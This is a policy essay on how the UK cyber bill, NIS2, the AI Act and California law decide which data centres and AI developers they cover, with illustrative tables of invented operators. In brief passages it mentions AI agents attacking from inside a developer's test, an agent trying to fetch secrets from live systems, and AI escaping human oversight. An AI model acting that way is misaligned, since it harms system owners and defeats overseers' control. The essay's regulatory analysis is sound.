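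Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have given them as much notice as possible, and they could have challenged a decision in the High Court. Before restarting, they would have had to reduce the risk and set up monitoring. The clause would also have required reports on the possible causes of AI emergencies. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists these causes as hostile use by states and others, autonomous cyber attacks, and AI that could escape human oversight.

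The clause applied to data centres, so it avoided the problem of classifying developers. A minister could have cut off a laboratory's cluster without first deciding whether the laboratory was a cloud company. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's founder, said the power would help if someone used British data centres for attacks or built superintelligent AI in Britain.

Location is also the clause's main limit, because a shutdown in the UK would not stop copies of a model running elsewhere, such as in Virginia. A building may also hold both an AI cluster and hospital records, so ministers would want a way to switch off the cluster without cutting off the records. The government did not endorse the clause, and the Commons finished its work on the bill on 16 June without adding it. On the same day, MPs rejected a demand for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77.

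Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea of an emergency shutdown power in the Lords, but the amendment there also failed. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology. Howse reports that ministers were exploring their own power in early September to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

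### The clause on AI agents

By October the government had decided to legislate on AI incidents but had not settled how. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major attack like a recent one on Australian healthcare. He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but nothing he announced would require them to comply.

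The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". This wording supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry that a reporting duty would apply only to the victims.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it a week later. The new clause deals with incidents caused by a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. It leaves important definitions to secondary legislation, and ministers will consult industry first, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Until those regulations exist, a developer cannot tell exactly which of its products the clause covers.

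Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives. Miller, who works for a firm that monitors AI agents, treats it as a way to gather information after an incident. Smith expects officials to test AI companies' platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. They could both be right if officials can use the power only after an incident, but it then extends to testing and sanctions.

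Such a power would reach developers in a way that the rest of the bill does not, because it starts from an event and traces the cause back to whoever made or ran the agent. Staff numbers and types of service would matter much less. Its weakness is that it applies only after harm has happened. Miller says that at his own company, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the defences stopped it. That caused no incident, and under the bill reporting such a near miss would be voluntary. He also objects that a company can't lose oversight of an agent if it never had any. Regulations could fix this by treating a lack of monitoring as a loss of oversight.

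Some peers wanted a more permanent supervisor. Lord Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' goodwill. Even willing developers cannot always give the institute access to their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing some frontier models, and that the institute had only recently resumed its tests, including one of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

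The Commons debated the Lords' changes on 24 November. Miller, writing after the debate, describes the clause as part of the bill. The committee report from the week before still lists mandatory incident reporting, model access and a power to halt deployment among the things the UK lacks. The bill was not yet law in early December.

### Slower access to new models

Smith objects to the clause mainly because it could make developers slower to offer new models in Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

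Delaying access to AI tools can weaken security as well as hurt business. In October someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs 70% of websites. Defenders who get such tools late have less time to find flaws before attackers do.

The figures don't show how much a cyber law would add to delays. The UK reached 7% without any law on frontier AI, so the delays there so far must have other causes, such as data protection rules or a company's own launch schedule. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, even though it has the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and many other rules. Even if regulation explained that whole difference, one clause about incidents would probably account for a small part of it.

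The Hugging Face intrusion also counts against Smith's objection. The agents attacked from inside a developer's test, so a company in Britain could have suffered the same attack whether or not the models were on sale there. A power to investigate such events sets no conditions on releasing a model. A developer might still hold back a product to avoid inspection, but it would gain little if the power applied to incidents wherever the developer was based. The objection is stronger against the approval or testing requirements that ministers might later add by regulation.

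### Developers as critical infrastructure

A government could avoid these questions of classification by naming frontier AI development as a separate critical sector. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes something similar for the United States. It calls a sector "security-critical" if it poses extreme risks to national security, and includes frontier AI development alongside sectors such as civil nuclear power and aviation. This definition is based on the harm a sector could cause, rather than the harm from losing its services, which is the basis for most infrastructure lists.

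Under the proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, explaining why the system does not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in the case. If OpenAI's case had said that agents in testing could not communicate with each other, the company would have had to report the first messages between its agents as soon as it discovered them, even if no attack had followed. This deals with near misses better than the British clause does. However, a developer that made vague claims would have less to report, so an official would need to check the case before accepting it.

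American law does not yet have a separate critical infrastructure sector for AI. The government's list of sixteen sectors includes information technology, and a large developer probably belongs there. Being on the list gives companies access to shared information and federal help, but imposes few duties by itself. The government can extend the list quickly. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure by announcement, without a new law. It could do the same for AI laboratories, but binding security rules would need authority from Congress. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan called for a centre to share information about AI security threats among infrastructure operators, but this sharing would also be voluntary.

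The European Commission's January 2026 proposal did not add AI developers to NIS2's annexes. Adding them would end the argument about whether an API is a cloud service. But a 40-person laboratory would still fall outside the directive unless the new entry also waived the size rule, as NIS2 already does for DNS providers.

Australia already has a power that comes closer. Its home affairs minister can privately declare a particular asset to be critical infrastructure if it relates to a listed sector, matters to national security, and would be at risk if its importance became public. The listed sectors include data storage and processing, and higher education and research. The minister could therefore declare a single research cluster that held valuable model weights, even if its owner was small and had no customers.

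## Comparing the methods for over-inclusion and gaps

Australia's private declarations could cover a research cluster that the European and British rules miss. Applying each method to the same operators shows how often it leaves such gaps.

### Nine operators

GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing. All the figures below are invented.

| Operator | Assumed facts |
|---|---|
| Hyperscale cloud company | 50,000 staff; several 100-megawatt data centres; trains no models of its own |
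| GPU rental firm | 60 staff; turnover of €70 million and more than that in assets; rents out 4,000 chips on demand from 8 megawatts of space in someone else's building |
| Large laboratory selling model access | 900 staff; sales of €2 billion; trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on rented chips; hospitals depend on its API |
| 40-person laboratory | No revenue; €5 billion in assets; trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on rented chips |
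| Laboratory keeping its models in-house | 300 staff; earns €200 million a year by licensing battery materials that its models design; trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on its own 60-megawatt cluster |
| Colocation site | 15 staff; turnover of €4 million; 2 megawatts of rack space for local firms |
| University | 5-megawatt supercomputer that only its own researchers use; no model above 10^24 FLOP |
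| Bank | 20,000 staff; 12-megawatt data centre for its own use; millions of people rely on its payments |
| Start-up | 12 staff; turnover of €1 million; adapted an open-weight model with 10^21 FLOP on rented chips |

The first five are the intended targets because they train frontier models or supply enough computing power to train or run one. The rental firm's chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The other four are not targets for this purpose, although a law about continuity might well cover the bank.

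Each operator is a single independent organisation active in both the EU and the UK, and any data centre it owns is in the UK. For NIS2, the API counts as a cloud service and the in-house laboratory as a research organisation. No member state has used its options to add universities or small operators. The bank counts as covered because the size rule selects it, although the EU's financial rules then replace most of its NIS2 duties.

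The British column applies only the bill's megawatt limits, not its separate class for cloud providers. The two compute columns cover anyone who trains a model above the threshold, whether or not the model is on sale, but the 10^26 column counts only companies with revenue above $500 million because California's heavier duties apply to them. The last column assumes that an authority asks whether an outage would seriously disrupt an essential service, as it would under the EU's critical entities directive, and always answers correctly.

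| | NIS2 size rule | UK megawatt rule | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and revenue | Individual designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | | | | | |
| Hyperscale cloud company | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPU rental firm | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Large laboratory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40-person laboratory | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| In-house laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
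| **Others** | | | | | |
| Colocation site | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| University | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bank | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Share of targets caught** | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| **Share of those caught that are targets** | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

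The set is illustrative, and the second share depends heavily on which harmless operators are in it. NIS2 scores 80% on that share here, but it actually covers perhaps 160,000 organisations. Even if 100 of those were intended targets, the share would be below 0.1%. The first share doesn't depend on the choice of harmless operators, but with only five targets in the set, each one changes it by 20 percentage points.

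Some results also depend on the assumptions about the law. The AI Act applies only to models on the EU market, so it probably would not cover the 40-person and in-house laboratories. The 10^25 rule would then catch one target instead of three. If the hyperscale company trained a frontier model, as several real ones do, both compute rules would catch one more target.

A training-compute rule would miss the GPU rental firm at any threshold, because the firm trains nothing. The authority in the last column makes no factual mistakes but still misses three targets, because an outage at any of them would not disrupt an essential service. If it considered theft and misuse instead of outages, it would designate all five, but only because the example gives it perfect knowledge. A real authority would first have to find out what the 40-person laboratory had built.

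### When a precise rule is worth its errors

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A megawatt limit is a rule, and "significant disruptive effects" is a standard. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the choice between them as a matter of cost. A precise rule reduces guesswork and litigation, but it takes information to write, gets some cases wrong, and goes out of date faster than a standard.

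*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. The cost of a rule therefore comes mostly once, at the start, whereas the cost of a standard mostly recurs with each case, so rules make sense for situations that come up often.

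Suppose a size rule costs €2 million to write and €1,000 per operator to apply, and its mistakes cause an average loss of €5,000 per operator. Individual assessment costs €200,000 to set up and €50,000 per operator, and its rarer mistakes cause an average loss of €1,000. For N operators, the totals are:

- size rule: €2,000,000 + €6,000 × N
- individual assessment: €200,000 + €51,000 × N

The rule and individual assessment cost the same at 40 operators. At 10,000 operators, the rule costs €62 million and individual assessment about €510 million. But if the rule's mistakes cost €50,000 or more per operator, individual assessment is cheaper for any number of operators.

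A general rule suits waterworks because they are numerous, similar and slow to change. There is a stronger case for assessing frontier AI developers individually, because they are few and differ from one another, and missing even one could have extremely serious consequences. However, this comparison leaves out the work of finding the operators. A simple numerical rule reduces that work because a company can check whether it meets the threshold and report that it does.

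The two categories are less distinct in practice than in theory. An authority designates a company before the company's duties begin, so the company does not have to guess its status, unlike a driver who must guess whether a court will call their driving reasonable. A firm that leases out a fixed cluster may not learn what "elastic" means in NIS2's definition of a cloud service until a regulator or court decides, even though the definition looks like a rule.

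Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. Simple rules are inaccurate because they are simple. A rule with more criteria could be as accurate as an official's judgement, but it would take more work to write and apply.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer did not consider a rule defective just because it was over- or under-inclusive, as DeCew explains in a review of his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He saw a rule as a generalisation that people follow even when it fails to serve its purpose. If Ofcom could ignore the 1-megawatt limit whenever the result seemed wrong, operators could not rely on the limit and would have reason to lobby Ofcom.

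Schauer's view is persuasive where officials are likely to judge badly or give in to pressure, and where the errors are tolerable. Covering a harmless colocation site wastes some money, but leaving out a laboratory whose model could help someone attack a power grid is a much worse error, and predictability is a poor reason to accept it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Legislators can improve the compromise in several ways.

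### Joining two tests

A law can require an operator to meet two tests or only one of them. The NIS2 size rule and the 10^25 FLOP rule give these results when combined:

| Rule | Share of targets caught | Share of those caught that are targets |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 size rule alone | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 10^25 FLOP alone | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Size rule **and** 10^25 FLOP | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
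| Size rule **or** 10^25 FLOP | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Joining the tests with "and" excludes the bank, but also the hyperscale company, the GPU rental firm and the 40-person laboratory. Joining them with "or" covers every target, but also the bank. For any two tests, an "and" rule misses every target that fails either one, so adding a second test cannot close a gap and may create more. An "or" rule covers every operator that either test wrongly includes.

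The size of the effect depends on whether the two tests misclassify different entities. Combining NIS2 and the FLOP rule with "or" works well because NIS2 covers the compute providers that the FLOP rule misses, and the FLOP rule covers the small laboratory that NIS2 misses. Combining the size rule and the megawatt rule with "and" works badly because it would still cover the bank, which meets both rules, but only two of the five targets.

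California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the 10^26 compute threshold and a revenue condition. The compute threshold alone would cover all three laboratories and nobody else in the set. Adding the revenue condition excludes two of these intended targets and corrects no over-inclusion, although it does spare developers that could not afford the duties.

Singapore's new licensing law works more like an "or" test, with a megawatt threshold for data centres and a revenue threshold for cloud companies. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are large enough to qualify. Some members of parliament asked whether the requirements would drive investment to neighbouring countries. Wider coverage imposes costs on more companies, and some may leave the country.

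### Exemptions and tiers

An exemption reduces over-inclusion by removing a whole class of operator. If NIS2 exempted banks, which already have their own EU security rules, it would cover four operators in the set, all of them targets. Exemptions are easy to apply, but they leave a gap if a target later appears in the exempt class. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek began inside a hedge fund, so an exemption for the whole financial sector would have exempted its early work.

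Legislators can limit that risk by attaching a condition to the exemption. The November 2025 version of the UK Parliament's cyber bill exempts cloud and managed service providers controlled by public authorities, unless they earn more than half their income commercially. A public research centre could lose the exemption if it started selling computing time on a large scale, but the condition would not stop it from training a dangerous model with public money.

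Tiers don't change the number of covered operators, but they make each case of over-inclusion less burdensome. California already has two tiers, and the lighter one applies to developers regardless of revenue. If the lighter tier's duties count as coverage, California's rule covers three of the five targets instead of one.

A legislator who can impose light duties can also set a lower threshold, which closes some gaps. However, this adds a second boundary for companies to contest and regulators to enforce. The tiers also have to reflect how much harm a company could cause. NIS2's tiers are based mostly on company size. The European Commission plans to move more companies into the lower tier, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, this would mainly change how authorities supervise them, not what they must do. California's tiers are based on revenue, so the 40-person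 laboratory would be in the lower tier.

### Presumptions and reserve powers

A rebuttable presumption lets an operator that meets the threshold prove that it does not belong in the class. Under the British megawatt rule, the bank and the colocation site could show that nobody trains or runs frontier models in their buildings. Every remaining operator would then be a target, but the rule would still catch only two of the five targets.

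The company prepares most of the rebuttal, but officials still have to check it. If half of the UK's 182 covered sites applied and each case took an official two weeks, the checks would occupy about four officials for a year. The work also grows if the law is unclear about what a company must disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that, under the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. If that is right, a developer could concede that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it poses no systemic risk.

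A reserve power reduces under-inclusion by letting an authority designate an operator that falls below a numerical threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the European Commission use the AI Act's reserve power to designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, because of the unusual kind of data it takes in and produces. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the Act's threshold. But a reserve power covers only what meets the law's basic definition, so the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is "general-purpose", which its own guidelines make difficult.

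The UK bill's power over critical suppliers has a similar limit, because it covers only companies that supply a regulated operator directly. If a hospital's software company rents GPUs from another firm, the health regulator could designate the software company but not the GPU firm, even if it knew how much the hospital depended on both. The regulator for digital services could designate the GPU firm only if the software company was a regulated digital or managed service provider.

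The bill also requires a designated supplier to tell the regulator, and provide evidence, if it reasonably believes it no longer meets the conditions for designation. Companies have a clear incentive to do so, which saves the regulator some of the work of keeping its list current.

In the example, NIS2 misses only the 40-person laboratory, and adding a reserve power that covers dangerous models would close that gap. But the authority would first have to learn that the laboratory exists, and a company with no customers is hard to notice. A duty to report large training runs would help officials find such companies and would cost much less than full security duties.

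### Scheduled revision

Raising the compute threshold reduces over-inclusion by shrinking the covered class, which Kumar and Manning showed grows every year, but it also widens the gaps. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

The AI Act lets the Commission itself amend the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that California requires an annual reassessment. The state leaves any change to the legislature. The UK government says the scope of its data centre rules will be "adjustable over time to reflect changes in technology, market dynamics and risk".

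In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal research institute LawAI acknowledges that an agency allowed to change definitions might extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, or might lack the staff and knowledge to update the definitions well. LawAI recommends regular reviews with a fixed procedure and timetable. Companies would then know when the threshold might change, which matters to a developer planning a training run months ahead.

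A formula could replace the review, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the AI Act has none. It also reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A threshold that rose at that pace from 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would have reached 1.6 × 10^26 in August 2026 and would reach 6.4 × 10^26 a year later. All three laboratories in the example would then be below the threshold.

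The Center for Data Innovation would rather have Congress require a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, which a federal AI centre would develop with industry and keep up to date. This definition would cover small but capable models, but applying it would require testing each model, which would bring back some of the work of individual assessment.

### Splitting a company, a site or a training run

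A company just above a limit can try to split itself into parts that are each below it. Kaplow (1997) notes in the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* that simple rules encourage such schemes, which is one reason to accept more complicated rules. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which counts the parts together.

Suppose a hosting firm with 60 staff and a turnover of €8 million splits into two companies of 30 staff, each small on its own. NIS2 counts linked enterprises together, so if the two share a parent company, the total is still 60. The EU's size definition also links companies controlled by the same person if they work in the same or neighbouring markets, so the founder could not avoid the combined count by owning both directly. Selling one to an unconnected buyer would separate the counts, but the founder would lose half the business.

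Splitting in two would not help the GPU rental firm, even if the halves' figures were not aggregated. Each half would have 30 staff but about €35 million in turnover and at least as much in assets, so it would exceed both financial limits for a small enterprise.

Aggregation can cause over-inclusion, because a small firm can count as large if it has a large owner, even one that has little to do with its systems. It also requires regulators to trace ownership, which is slow when the owners are abroad.

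It is harder to decide what counts as one site. An operator could build two 0.9-megawatt halls side by side and claim that each is a separate data centre below the British limit. Ofcom could treat them as one 1.8-megawatt site, but the bill has no test for when halls should be combined. Shared power, cooling or management would be sensible tests.

The same bill has a much more careful aggregation rule for companies that control household devices remotely. It adds the maximum power the devices can draw to the maximum they can feed back. A home battery that can charge and discharge at 5 kilowatts therefore counts as 10 kilowatts, and 30,000 such batteries reach the 300-megawatt limit. Devices still count towards the company's total if a contractor passes on the company's signals. They also count towards the contractor's total if the company permits it to adjust those signals.

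That rule suits the risk, because an attacker who controls the batteries can switch them all at once. Thirty scattered data centres of 0.9 megawatts each do not usually fail together, so adding up their capacity would overstate the danger from a fire or flood. Adding it up would be reasonable if one management system controlled all thirty, since a single intruder could shut them all down. An aggregation rule for data centres could therefore add up capacity only across sites under common remote control.

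Developers can also divide a training run, for example by training a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, renaming it and training it further with another 6 × 10^24. A rule that counted each stage separately would miss a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 in total, which is why the AI Act counts cumulative compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out much of their work if the count covered only a single start-to-finish training run or ignored discarded versions. Its broader count closes more gaps but requires developers to record far more work.

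Regulating the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would give developers a stronger incentive to split the company instead of the model, so a spending test would need ownership rules like those in NIS2. LawAI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because the thresholds are clear, measurable and related to the risk.

All these aggregation rules depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that governments rely on developers' own reports and have no independent technical way to check that a compute figure is right or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. A developer could therefore stay below a compute threshold on paper by lying, without splitting anything.
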